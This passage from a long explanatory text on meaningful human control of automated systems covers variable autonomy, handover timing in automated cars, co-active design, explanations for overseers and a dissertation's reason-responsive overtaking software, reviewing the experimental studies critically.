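Variable autonomy is a design in which the division of control between person and machine can change during operation. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) describes a range from full autonomy to complete manual control, in which a person can take over all or part of the system. Examples include a driver taking the wheel when an automated car reaches roadworks and a recruiter switching off the interview tool's recommendations for one unusual vacancy.

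### Who may start a change

*A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2024) sorts systems by who can change the level of autonomy. Only the person can under human initiative, only the machine can under machine initiative, and either can under mixed initiative. The review uses the term "adjustable autonomy" only for human initiative, while Methnani and colleagues use it for variable autonomy in general.

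Each form depends on the person or the machine detecting a problem. A person who has stopped watching will not take over, and a machine that cannot detect its own errors will not hand over control. Mixed initiative covers both cases, unless the person and the machine both miss the problem.

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) compares these forms in two experiments. Operators either drove a robot with a joypad or clicked on a map and let it navigate there itself. Sensor noise hampered the robot in one part of the course, and in another, the operators had to solve puzzles while driving. In simulation, 16 people finished in 418.5 seconds on average under human initiative, 392.3 under machine initiative and 374.2 under mixed initiative. But they had all done the human-initiative trial seven months before the other two, so practice may explain the improvement.

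In the second experiment, 12 people drove a real robot through a university building, with the order of the trials varied. They took 328 seconds under human initiative and 350 under mixed initiative, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only human initiative was significantly faster than manual driving, which took 366 seconds. This more careful comparison provides no evidence that it helps to let the robot initiate changes in autonomy.

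The simulated trials also show why workload is a poor guide to control. Operators rated their workload lowest under machine initiative, when they could not switch, at 29 out of 100, compared with 33 under mixed initiative and 44 under human initiative. A designer who wanted only to minimize workload would therefore take the choice away from the operator. One participant remarked that "even if I completely neglect the robot", it would still do something useful. That may be true on a test course, but believing it can lead people to stop supervising.

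### Shared and traded control

In traded control, the person and the machine take turns, so each transfer happens at a definite moment. In shared control, both act on the same task at once. The labels are unreliable, since *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020) reverses the two definitions. A requirement should therefore state who acts and when, rather than rely on the label.

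Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tested both designs on a robot arm that a person steers with a gamepad. The arm's movement follows this formula:

movement = α × machine's command + (1 − α) × person's command

When the person does nothing, α is 1 and the machine is in full control. As soon as the person steers, α drops to 0 in the traded version and to 0.5 in the simplest shared version. A third version gives the machine more weight the more closely its direction agrees with the person's.

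Thirteen people used the real arm for tasks such as stacking cups. The machine alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts, and people steering alone in 34.5%. The success rate was 77.4% with traded control, 67.2% with the agreement-based version and 64.3% with equal blending. In simulation, the agreement-based version did best at 75.0%, while equal blending matched manual control at 44.0%. It did not reduce workload there either, probably because one task required people to keep pushing against the machine. Zhou and colleagues compared each version with manual control but not with the other versions, so the ranking is only suggestive.

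These figures measure success at the task. Traded control also helps with tracing, because a log can record who was in control at each moment. When the person's and the machine's commands are blended equally, the arm can make a movement that neither commanded. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares shared and traded control in a driving simulator, including whether drivers felt they had enough control.

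### The argument that variable autonomy supports control

Methnani and colleagues argue that a fixed human role is a poor way to keep control, and they think the role should change with circumstances. A person who must approve every step slows the system down and may lack the information to decide well. A supervisor may trust the machine too much and rarely intervene, or trust it too little and intervene constantly. If people aren't involved during operation, they can't correct mistakes.

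Methnani and colleagues' main argument is that a transfer of control works only if designers have specified beforehand who may transfer what to whom, when and why. These decisions assign roles and responsibilities, so an investigator can later establish who was supposed to act. They therefore call variable autonomy an instance of "accountability by design".

Changing the system's autonomy during operation also requires transparency, because a person taking over needs to know what the system was doing and why. The system has to provide the right amount of information at the right time, in a form the person can understand immediately. Operators and developers need different information about the same events, and too much information can make an operator less aware of the situation.

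Methnani and colleagues apply the argument to the Apple Card, a credit card whose algorithm gave some women much lower limits than their husbands, even when the women had better credit scores. Goldman Sachs had supplied the system, and Apple's representatives could not explain its decisions. Applicants had to wait six months to appeal. New York's financial regulator did not find unlawful discrimination but criticized the lack of transparency and the poor response to complaints. Methnani and colleagues argue that, with variable autonomy, a representative with a defined role could have taken over the decision and explained it.

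The example is a good argument for appeals, but a bank could offer those without changing the algorithm's autonomy. A system can also have variable autonomy without clear roles, like a car that returns control to an unprepared driver. Variable autonomy gives designers a reason to settle these questions, but Methnani and colleagues' claim that it is a way of "ensuring" meaningful human control seems too strong, and they report no experiment. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of teams of people and AI, finds that more machine autonomy is not uniformly good or bad, and that the results depend partly on how smoothly responsibility shifts.

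### Designing a transfer

Designers first have to decide what people and the system can hand over to each other. Methnani and colleagues distinguish a system's permissions, its assigned tasks and its access to information, each of which can vary separately. For example, the interview tool could lose its permission to propose rejections but keep recommending candidates.

Something then has to trigger the transfer of control. The 2019 robot compared its speed towards the goal with the speed an ideal planner would achieve. The first version switched control whenever the smoothed difference exceeded a fixed threshold, but it switched too often to be usable. The researchers replaced it with a version that used more gradual rules and did not switch while the robot was reversing, since whoever was in control was presumably getting out of trouble.

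*Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes its autonomy based on the operator's emotional state. While the operator steers two robot arms, software estimates this state from their face, heartbeat and arm movements. If signs of stress, frustration, fatigue or sadness stay above a threshold for one second, and enough time has passed since the last intervention, the system takes over one arm and the operator keeps control of the other.

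The software identified the operator's state correctly only 26% of the time. Even so, the ten people who had this assistance rated their overall control at 7.4 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for ten who steered unaided. On the hardest task, however, the assisted group completed 40% of the task on average, compared with 53% for the unaided group. The groups are too small to draw firm conclusions from either difference, but the results suggest that evaluations should measure people's sense of control separately from their performance.

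The moral importance of a decision is a more direct trigger for changing autonomy when the goal is meaningful human control. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) describes a robot that makes routine decisions itself and passes morally sensitive ones to its operator, such as choosing between rescuing a victim and keeping firefighters safe. The operator can reassign any decision at any time, which matters most when the robot fails to recognize that a decision is sensitive. All five experts in a focus group thought that an overloaded operator missing such a case would indicate a lack of meaningful human control.

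The person also has to notice the warning. In Liang and colleagues' study, operators concentrated on the camera image and overlooked pop-up messages, which led to minor conflicts over the controls. The 2019 robot used an alarm like an aircraft's engine-failure alarm, a spoken announcement of the new mode and an on-screen message.

Designers must also decide who may refuse a transfer of control. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) describes a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. If the car handed over control completely at the first touch, the jerk could cause the accident the driver feared. Letting the car refuse takeovers in general would be worse for human control, since the driver may be right. A reasonable compromise is to let the car ignore a sudden jerk but not a deliberate takeover.

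Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, give the person the stronger position. The person can override the machine alone, but the machine can take control from the person only if both agree. In simplified form, their rule says that an override is worthwhile when

expected saving from human control ≥ cost of taking over / probability that the person intervenes

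If taking over carries a penalty of 2 units and the person intervenes half the time, the saving must be at least 4 units. If the person intervenes one time in ten, it must be at least 20. The rule therefore leaves the machine in charge for longer when its supervisor is inattentive, which may be efficient but hardly gives the supervisor more control. Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone, without human participants.

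Finally, the design must specify what happens if nobody responds. The easiest option is for the system to do nothing until a person approves. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which seven novices instructed two robot arms in plain language, checked the plans from a language model and pressed "Go". All 14 instructions led to the intended actions. The novices took 198 seconds on average to reach that point, compared with 300 for an expert who entered the plan by hand, though the comparison was not controlled. In a separate test on 600 requests, about 18% of the plans contained an error. Because the novices' plans all matched their intentions, the pilot does not show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

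### A car with five states

A moving car cannot wait for approval. The table shows hypothetical rules for the supervised car described earlier, with a camera added to monitor the driver.

| State | Who drives | When the car enters it | When the car leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Driver | The trip starts, or the driver takes over | To automated: the driver requests it, conditions are within the car's domain, the driver is watching the road, and 30 seconds have passed since the last transfer |
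| Automated | Car, with the driver supervising | The conditions for leaving manual hold | To manual: the driver takes over. To takeover request: the car predicts a problem and the driver has time to respond. To fallback: the driver does not have time |
| Takeover request | Car | An alarm sounds and a voice gives the reason | To manual: the driver takes over. To fallback: the deadline passes |
| Fallback | Car | There is too little time, or the driver has not responded | To manual: the driver takes over. To stopped: the car comes to rest, on the hard shoulder if possible |
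| Stopped | Nobody | The car is stationary, with its hazard lights on | To manual: the driver restarts the car |

To take over, the driver must look at the road and either press a button or steer steadily for half a second. The 30-second wait prevents control from passing back and forth. If the camera fails, the system should classify the driver as not watching.

Whenever the car is driving, it can reach a safer state without the driver's help. If a takeover request could end only with the driver taking over, the design would assume that every driver responds.

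### When it is too late to hand over

Whether a takeover is possible depends on a simple subtraction:

spare time = time available before harm − (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h and detects a blocked lane 400 metres ahead. The figures here are invented. At that speed the car would reach the obstacle in 14.4 seconds, but it needs 96 metres to stop, whether the system or the driver brakes. Braking therefore has to begin within 10.9 seconds. If the driver needs 2 seconds to notice the alarm, 5 to understand the situation and 3 to take the wheel and start braking, that leaves 0.9 seconds to spare.

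In fog, the car might detect the obstacle only 200 metres ahead. Braking would then have to begin within 3.7 seconds, but the driver would still need 10. An alarm would make the driver appear responsible for a decision they could not make in time. The car should go straight to fallback and start braking.

At 100 km/h, this driver needs about 375 metres in total. A driver who took 26 seconds, the slowest time in the research Calvert and colleagues cite, would need about 820 metres. At 50 km/h, the first driver would need only about 165 metres, so a takeover would be possible even in the fog. Lowering the automated mode's speed limit in fog would probably improve the driver's control more than a louder alarm would.

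The interview tool has the same problem, but its deadline is measured in days. If no reviewer has opened a candidate's file by the time results are due, the tool should hold the rejection or send the candidate to a recruiter. Confirming the rejection automatically would treat the lack of review as a decision to reject.

### Whether people can still take over

Margondai and colleagues direct their objection about lost skills at variable autonomy in particular, because a design may let people take over when they no longer have the skills to do so. The assumption that people can take over is common. The 2019 robot study states that whoever receives control must be able to correct the problem, and Banik and Hovakimyan's model treats a transfer as certain to succeed once person and machine both want it. The objection is less fair to Methnani and colleagues, who warn that people may not respond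 and may lose their skills, though they do not explain how to prevent this.

Margondai and colleagues ran no experiment to test this objection and describe their paper as theoretical. They support the objection with other researchers' data, from the colonoscopy study and from earlier automation research in which people responded more slowly and made more errors after a long time without control. They have no direct evidence for their more distinctive claim, that the ability to take over holds up for a while and then falls sharply beyond a threshold. A steady decline would refute that claim, but a test would have to follow individuals, because an average over people with different thresholds could look like a steady decline.

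Even a small loss can make a takeover impossible without any change to the software. If the driver in the example came to need 7 seconds instead of 5 to understand the situation, the 0.9 seconds to spare would become a shortfall of 1.1 seconds.

Margondai and colleagues propose a "recovery mechanism", in which the person stops the AI's output, has a quiet period to think, and then gets full authority back. This might suit a doctor with an hour to decide, but a driver with eleven seconds could not use it. They also suggest that doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. They cite a 2021 experiment in which similar measures made people less likely to follow wrong advice, although participants found them more effort and liked them less. That experiment measured reliance on AI within a session, not loss of skill over months. Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has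 yet shown that any measure prevents long-term loss of skill.

Margondai and colleagues also recommend having people practice regularly without AI and recording how well they perform. For the car, the record could include each driver's takeover time in periodic simulator tests. If a driver's time rises above the 10.9 seconds available, the car should drive more slowly or stop offering automation on that kind of road. The researchers would also make the transfer of responsibility depend on whether the person has regained the capacity to decide. A driver who grabs the wheel one second before a crash would share responsibility with those who designed and deployed the car.

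## Building compatible representations in people and machines

The driver of the five-state car takes over by looking at the road and steering steadily for half a second. Suppose a driver who is only supervising rests a hand on the wheel and accidentally pulls it for that long. The car switches to manual, but the driver misses the message and thinks the automation is still on. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 83 metres in the next three seconds with nobody steering. Conversely, a driver may think a brief tug was enough to take over when the car has ignored it, and the driver and the automation then steer against each other.

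Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the second of their four properties, appropriate and mutually compatible representations, with a driver who is confused about who has control. A representation is what a person or machine holds to be true about the task, the situation and the other party. The driver has reason to avoid an obstacle and the skill to do so, but does not steer around it while thinking the car is steering.

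### What each side needs to represent

The representations should cover the tasks, who does what, the desired outcome, the environment, and each party's abilities and limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the human reasons identified in the moral ODD. Since these reasons can change, people and machines both need a way to update their representations.

"Compatible" can reasonably be taken to mean that the person's and the machine's representations match wherever one relies on the other. The rest can differ. A driver should know that the car's cameras have a shorter range in fog, but doesn't need to know how the camera software works. The car needs an estimate of this driver's response time, which the driver may not know. The property also includes the word "appropriate", presumably because even identical representations can be wrong. For example, the car could crash if the driver and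 the camera software both mistake a white trailer for open sky.

Designers must also choose how detailed the representations should be. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask whether a car needs only a pedestrian's position and path, or also their height, age and intentions. Knowing age could help the car predict that a child will run into the road, but it would also let the car treat people differently by age in an emergency, which the moral operational design domain (ODD) may forbid.

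### Co-active design

To work out who needs to know what, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend co-active design, a method from Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*. Catholijn Jonker, one of the thirteen Delft researchers, helped to develop it. Designers list the points at which people and machines depend on each other, and then provide three things for each. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) defines them for both sides:

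- Observability: each can see the relevant parts of the other's status, and what the team knows about the task and environment.
- Predictability: each can predict the other's actions well enough to rely on them.
- Directability: each can direct the other's behaviour.

*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the method as a cycle in which designers identify the dependencies and possible ways to support them, build the supports they select, and evaluate the change using performance data and feedback from people. One team used the method to design its operator interface for a 2015 robotics competition.

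*Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) applies the analysis to a robot and its operator opening a door. The chart breaks the task into small parts, with arrows for the dependencies and a colour for each part. Green parts generally work, yellow parts are not fully reliable, orange parts are unreliable enough to affect whatever depends on them, and red parts are missing or never work.

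*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) turns similar colours into scores, from 3 for green to 0 for red, and adds them up for each team member. A total can be misleading, so it is safer to look at each member's worst colour. For example, a machine with three greens and a red scores 9, which is higher than the 8 for a machine with four yellows, although the first machine cannot do one of the tasks at all.

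For the interview-scoring tool, an invented chart might begin like this:

| Who relies on whom | Observability | Predictability | Directability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer on the tool, to score answers properly | The tool marks passages it could not transcribe | Reviewers know which kinds of answer it scores badly | Reviewers can exclude an answer from the score |
| Tool on the reviewer, to catch wrong rejections | The log shows whether the reviewer played the recording | The vendor has measured how many errors reviewers catch | The tool can require a reviewer to play a doubtful passage |
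| Applicant on the tool, to score what matters for the job | Applicants can read the transcript | Applicants see the criteria before recording | Applicants can correct the transcript |

In the original scenario, nearly every cell would be red, since neither the applicants nor the employer receives an explanation. Filling in the last row creates a new problem, because applicants who can predict the scoring can also rehearse for it. *A Design Trajectory Map* criticizes co-active design for neglecting robustness and security, and this problem is an example. The method has helped engineers build robots that work well with their operators, but this does not yet show that it keeps anyone responsible for what the robots do.

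### Three meanings of "competence"

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider it key that employers, job seekers and the AI used in hiring all use the same meaning of competence. Soft skills such as teamwork and creativity are especially difficult because their meaning varies between jobs and people disagree about it.

Suppose the employer takes teamwork to mean covering for absent colleagues. An applicant thinks it means leading a project, so she talks about a project she led. The model has no definition of teamwork and relies on a pattern from recordings of employees with good reviews, who happened to smile a lot and say "we". Everyone who reads the teamwork score of 62 in the report thinks they know what it means.

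Three requirements would reduce this confusion. The figures are guesses, like the earlier ones for this tool.

1. For each vacancy, the employer describes every trait by at least three things a person would do at work, and applicants see the descriptions before they record. To test this, the team gives applicants and recruiters a list of 20 actions, asks which ones count as teamwork in this job, and compares the answers.
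2. The tool ranks answers as people who know the job would. Three experienced employees separately choose the better answer in each of 50 pairs. Where all three agree, the tool must make the same choice at least nine times in ten.
3. For each proposed rejection, the tool shows the passages that lowered the score most. The team deletes those passages from a sample of recordings and checks that the scores rise.

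The second test also checks the employer's choice of trait. If the three employees agree on only 20 of the 50 pairs, the trait is probably too vague for anyone to score, and the employer should drop it. Even if they agree, they could share a prejudice, for example in favour of confident speakers, so the team would still need to compare pass rates between groups.

### How machines learn about people

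Every machine that works with people is built on assumptions about them, which may be unwritten. The interview tool relies on the assumption that facial expressions reveal something about conscientiousness. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want developers to validate such assumptions. They suggest building tested models of human behaviour into the software, or combining patterns learned from data with explicit concepts. A machine can also test what a person knows before committing to an action. For instance, a car might drift slightly towards the next lane to check whether the driver objects before it changes lanes.

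Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what people want from what they do. It estimates the reward function, a numerical description of someone's goals, that would best explain their behaviour. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that this is enough to discover people's preferences, because human planning departs systematically from the rationality the method assumes.

Suppose a recruiter wants to choose the best candidates regardless of the time of day, but gets tired as the day goes on. The recruiter passes 50% of candidates in the morning and 30% of equally good ones in the afternoon. A program that assumes people always act on their preferences will infer that this recruiter prefers morning candidates. Random mistakes would average out over many decisions, but this one recurs every afternoon, so more data will only make the program more confident in the wrong answer.

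Even if the program allows for mistakes, it may be unable to distinguish a tired recruiter with no preference about the time of day from an alert one who dislikes afternoon candidates, because both could make exactly the same choices. It needs other evidence, such as the recruiter's decisions after a rest or an answer to a direct question. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues still think the method could help keep representations aligned, and it might work well for suggesting preferences that a person then confirms or rejects.

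Asking people directly about their values can also mislead, because their answers may not match their decisions. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) had 21 people without medical training act as doctors in a simulated pandemic, with three intensive care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients. After a first round of deciding alone, the participants said whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a bed, and in whose favour. The researchers then scored every decision as consistent with these answers (+1), inconsistent (−1) or unrelated (0). The first-round decisions averaged −0.02, so participants' stated values did not seem to influence their choices.

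The researchers blame their questions, which were too abstract to evoke the emotions of a real decision. The scoring may also be at fault. In another round, an agent programmed with each participant's answers made all the decisions and scored −0.14 on average. If the score cannot detect values that the researchers programmed in, it is weak evidence that people lack those values.

People's answers also change. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets chose among five ways to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. When the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 30 of them changed their answer, and 28 of those changed it again after the opposite advice. The robot was about as persuasive as the human, as 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot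 adviser changed their first answer and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser did. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. Even so, a system that advises people before asking about their values may record its own influence, so it should ask first.

### Explaining the machine to people

People can learn about a system from training, its interface and its explanations. Training is most useful for oversight if it includes cases the system gets wrong. An interface can show limits directly. For example, the five-state car could shade the stretch of road its sensors currently cover, so the driver would notice when fog cut that stretch from 400 metres to 200.

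van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, distinguish three types of explanation. A confidence explanation says how sure the system is, for example by counting how often it was right in similar cases. A feature attribution lists what influenced a decision, but not why it was important. A contrastive explanation says why the system chose one option over another.

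In an early experiment, seven health professionals assigned simulated patients to intensive care, a ward or home. They worked first alone, then with an agent that gave advice, then with one that shared the patients with them, and finally with one that decided everything. Afterwards, they all called the agents' explanations useful, but they had seldom used them during the task, mainly because they had no time. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one said.

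The agent's advice came from the answers of ten non-experts, but the professionals assumed that it represented what doctors in general would decide, and one ignored the explanations for that reason. One line on the screen about where the advice came from might have helped more than all the explanations. The study had seven people, no comparison group and the same order for everyone, so it can suggest such problems but not measure how common they are.

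*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 72 people supervised two simulated firefighting robots, one after the other. The software rated the moral sensitivity of each decision from 0 to 6. One robot passed decisions rated above 3.5 to the person, while the more autonomous one passed only those above 5.0. Participants could reassign any decision. All of them saw the sensitivity rating, but one group also saw how much each feature of the situation had contributed to it, and another also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

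People who saw the consequences took over more decisions. With the more autonomous robot, they took over increasingly often as the rating rose beyond 4.1, while the other groups' rates stayed flat. This is encouraging because the explanation seemed to prompt people to intervene when more was at stake, not just to intervene more often. But the researchers wrote the consequences by hand, and software in a real fire would have to predict them.

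The explanations did not significantly change the overall score for meaningful human control. That score is the lowest of five measures, so improving one of them can leave it unchanged. The lowest measure was most often the person's understanding of the robot. Participants took over only 27% of the decisions that the researchers thought the more autonomous robot should not have kept. Explaining consequences looks worthwhile, but it did not make people intervene reliably.

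### When more information makes things worse

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, propose a theory of why explanations can harm the people who receive them. Explanations make people question their own judgement, which uses up working memory, and beyond some point they feel less in control and disengage. The theory expresses the trend in felt control as:

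trend = μ₀ − βI − γI²

I is the amount of information, μ₀ is the trend in felt control without any information, and β and γ determine how quickly information becomes a burden. If μ₀ is 0.06 per minute and β and γ are both 0.01, felt control grows by about 4% a minute with one unit of information. With two units it is stable on average, and with three it shrinks by about 6% a minute, leaving 55% after ten minutes.

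These numbers are invented, and Margondai and Mouloua tested the theory only in simulations based on their own equations. Such simulations show what the theory predicts, not whether people behave that way. Oddly, the formula also implies that someone who receives no information feels more and more in control. That may be true of some supervisors, but it doesn't justify keeping them uninformed. Margondai and Mouloua recommend withholding information when a person's capacity is depleted. An overseer could need a warning most at that moment, so it would be safer to give them fewer cases.

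The theory has limited data behind it. Margondai and Mouloua cite a study in which physicians achieved 55% with explanations of a whole model and 81–87% with explanations of single decisions. These explanations differ in kind as well as length, so the result does not isolate the effect of length. In the firefighting experiment, the measure covering time pressure and keeping an overview was the lowest of the five in 24% of cases when people saw consequences, compared with about 16% for the other groups. This is consistent with the idea that explanations take attention, but the researchers did not report a test of the difference. The clearest evidence probably comes from the health professionals who had no time to read, though their problem was the pace of the task as much as the amount of text.

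Simplifying the overseer's choice can do harm too. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable. People with one option made better decisions than the rest, as expected, because the AI always left the right action available when there was one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with one option then felt less responsible and less knowledgeable than the others, but did not hold the developer more responsible. Those with two options felt as responsible as those with six, though they were no more accurate. The experiment did not vary explanations, and it measured how knowledgeable people felt rather than testing their knowledge.

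### Testing an overseer's understanding

A team can test whether people understand a system by asking them about it, having them predict what it will do, or seeing whether they notice its mistakes.

Verhagen and colleagues paused each task twice and asked eight multiple-choice questions each time, half about the situation and half about the robot. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but people can know the answers and still fail to use them under pressure. The questions may also draw attention to things people would otherwise have missed. Participants did worse on a less direct question asked afterwards. Only 38 of the 72 said they had observed a difference between the two robots, although one robot left 71% of decisions to people and the other left 19%.

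Predicting a system's behaviour is closer to what an overseer has to do. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) describes an online study in which people read a robot's judgement on a dilemma and then did a prediction task, to test whether they had understood its moral principle. The choice of cases matters because a robot that minimizes deaths and one that never harms anyone will often do the same thing. The interview tool's reviewers see only proposed rejections, so they could predict every recommendation in their own files by always answering "reject". They should be tested on a mixture of files, including pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as lighting. Even perfect prediction would not show that reviewers can tell when the tool is wrong, because someone may correctly predict that it will reject people with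 a certain accent and see nothing wrong with that.

The most demanding test is to include known errors and count how many the person finds. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a student thesis, reports that people who did triage with a biased agent did not correct for its bias. The agent gave no explanations, but this result alone does not show that explanations would have helped.

An error test has to count false alarms as well as the errors reviewers find. Suppose 10 of 100 files contain errors, and a reviewer flags 30 files, including 8 of the 10. The reviewer has found 80% of the files with errors, but 22 of the 30 flags are wrong. Another reviewer could find all 10 by flagging every file. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, and reviewers who know about the test will look harder than usual. For soft skills, the team may not agree on which scores are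 errors.

People who decide in advance need a different test. Van Diggelen and colleagues propose measuring "moral ability", which means having enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to decide well and understand the moral complications. People who decide in advance must be able to predict the moral context accurately enough. For instance, the head of recruitment should be able to say, before anyone applies, which applicants a new pass mark will exclude. The employer can then compare that forecast with what happens.

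The tracing condition also requires people to know that others may legitimately blame them for the outcome, which none of these tests measures. An employer could ask both the reviewers and the head of recruitment who would have to answer to a wrongly rejected candidate, and for what. If each names the other, the employer has a responsibility gap, even if both passed every other test.

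## Programming a system to respond to human reasons

Even a system that its overseer understands perfectly may respond to the wrong things. Tracking is a condition on the system's own behaviour, so somebody has to put the relevant reasons into the software. Suryana (2026) does this for automated cars in a Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*. Suryana asks experts which reasons should guide a car, turns some of those reasons into formulas, and uses the formulas to check and compare the car's possible paths.

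The main case comes from a video of a Tesla driving itself slowly behind a cyclist. A double solid line prohibited crossing into the other lane, which was empty.

### What eighteen experts said

Suryana interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles from the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry. Their fields included motion planning, human factors, ethics and law.

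The interviews began with a general question about what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The answers fell into 13 categories of reasons, including safety, rule compliance, efficiency, comfort, fairness and environmental impact. The last four interviews added no new category. The researchers also sorted the reasons into four levels, from moral norms to steering and braking, which roughly follow the scale from distal to proximal reasons. The levels are less reliable than the list of reasons, because the researchers often disagreed about them before settling them by discussion. On a measure where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.77 for moral reasons but at most 0.22 for strategic reasons and 0.18 for operational reasons.

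The experts then watched the cyclist video, with the added detail that the passenger had to get to a meeting. Suryana asked what the car would do and why, but some of them also said what it should do. The dissertation cites six who wanted the car to overtake despite the line. They argued, among other things, that a car close behind makes a cyclist uneasy and that slow driving disrupts traffic. Only one, the sole legal specialist, said the car should stay behind.

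Finally, the experts ranked the wishes of three people: a cyclist who wants a safe distance, a policymaker who wants everyone to keep to their lane, and a passenger who wants to arrive on time. One expert refused, saying that legal and safety obligations should settle the matter. Twelve of the other 17 put the cyclist first, and five put the policymaker first. Ten put the passenger last. Suryana derives from these answers the principle that the car should protect the most vulnerable people first and obey the law by default, and may break a traffic rule only if this is safe and serves the public, not just its occupants.

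This principle is reasonable, but it is based on what experts think about cyclists and policymakers, and the ranking question had already defined what those groups want. Suryana also warns that the sample reflects mostly Western views.

### From a reason to a number

The software covers only three people, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how well the car's behaviour fits their reasons. A score stays at 1 until the car passes some limit, and then falls exponentially:

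score = e^(−0.2 × amount beyond the limit)

| Reason | What the software measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker: obeying the lane rule | Metres over the centre line | 0 m |
| Driver: saving time | Seconds spent within 12 m of the cyclist | 10 s |
| Cyclist: safety | Distance from the car | 8 m |
| Cyclist: comfort | Seconds with the car within 8 m | 5 s |

After 12 seconds close behind the cyclist, for example, the driver's score is e^(−0.4), or 0.67. The cyclist's score is the safety score multiplied by the comfort score. The formula for the cyclist's safety score is correct in the dissertation's fourth chapter, but the third chapter reverses its sign, so the score rises as the car gets closer.

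Suryana bases the limits on studies of drivers and cyclists. The exponential shape has less support. Suryana defends it partly with research on how people misjudge probabilities, which is weak evidence of how quickly a driver loses patience.

### A supervisory layer

These scores feed a supervisory layer that runs alongside the car's ordinary software:

1. A planner searches for a path, weighing its length, its smoothness, the distance from obstacles and the traffic rules. It normally treats the oncoming lane almost like an obstacle.
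2. A controller steers the car along the path and avoids collisions.
3. At each time step, the supervisory layer calculates all three people's scores.
4. If any score falls below 0.7, the planner searches again, with a lower penalty for entering the oncoming lane.

In simulation, the car without this layer stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the layer, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The car then overtook and finished in 18 seconds.

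The layer worked as its designer intended, but the driver's lost time triggered the illegal manoeuvre, and the experts had ranked that reason lowest. The cyclist also benefited because the car stopped following, but the software would have reacted to the driver's impatience alone. To follow the experts' principle, it would also have to check that crossing the line benefits somebody outside the car.

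Suryana describes the layer as an alarm that does not choose between conflicting reasons. The threshold of 0.7 is also hard to set. A lower one would make the car respond late, and a higher one would make it keep replanning.

### Scoring the alternatives

To compare paths, Suryana first averages each reason's score over the time steps of a path. If *f* is the score at one step and there are *N* steps:

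*F* = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*_N) / *N*

A person may have several reasons, each with a weight *α*. People have weights too, written *w*. Both sets of weights add up to 1:

person's score = sum of (*α* × *F*) over that person's reasons

combined score = sum of (*w* × person's score) over all people

The final score is the combined score multiplied by a balance factor *B*, which is meant to discourage designers from neglecting anyone. With *n* people and ideal weights *w*\*, normally equal:

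*B* = [1 − √(Σ(*w* − *w*\*)² / *n*) / √(Σ*w*\*²)] × smallest value of *w*/*w*\*

*B* is 1 when the weights are ideal and 0 when anyone's weight is 0.

This example uses the dissertation's constants with invented positions. The car has been close behind the cyclist for 10 seconds, and the software scores the moments 2, 4 and 6 seconds later. If the car overtakes, it is beside the cyclist at 2 seconds and more than 12 metres ahead by 4 seconds.

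| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Combined, equal weights | Combined, 60% cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 2 m away, 0.5 m over the line | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.875 | 0.832 |
| Pass 3 m away, 1.5 m over the line | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.864 | 0.834 |
| Stay 10 m behind | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.825 | 0.895 |

With equal weights, the closest pass scores highest overall. An extra metre of room raises the cyclist's score by only 0.02, but it takes the car further over the line and lowers the policymaker's score by 0.05.

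Suryana's simulation compared staying behind a cyclist with passing at a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, the small-gap pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. This result is awkward because the dissertation itself describes the small-gap pass as showing limited regard for the cyclist. More weight on the cyclist favoured the large gap, and more weight on the policymaker favoured staying behind.

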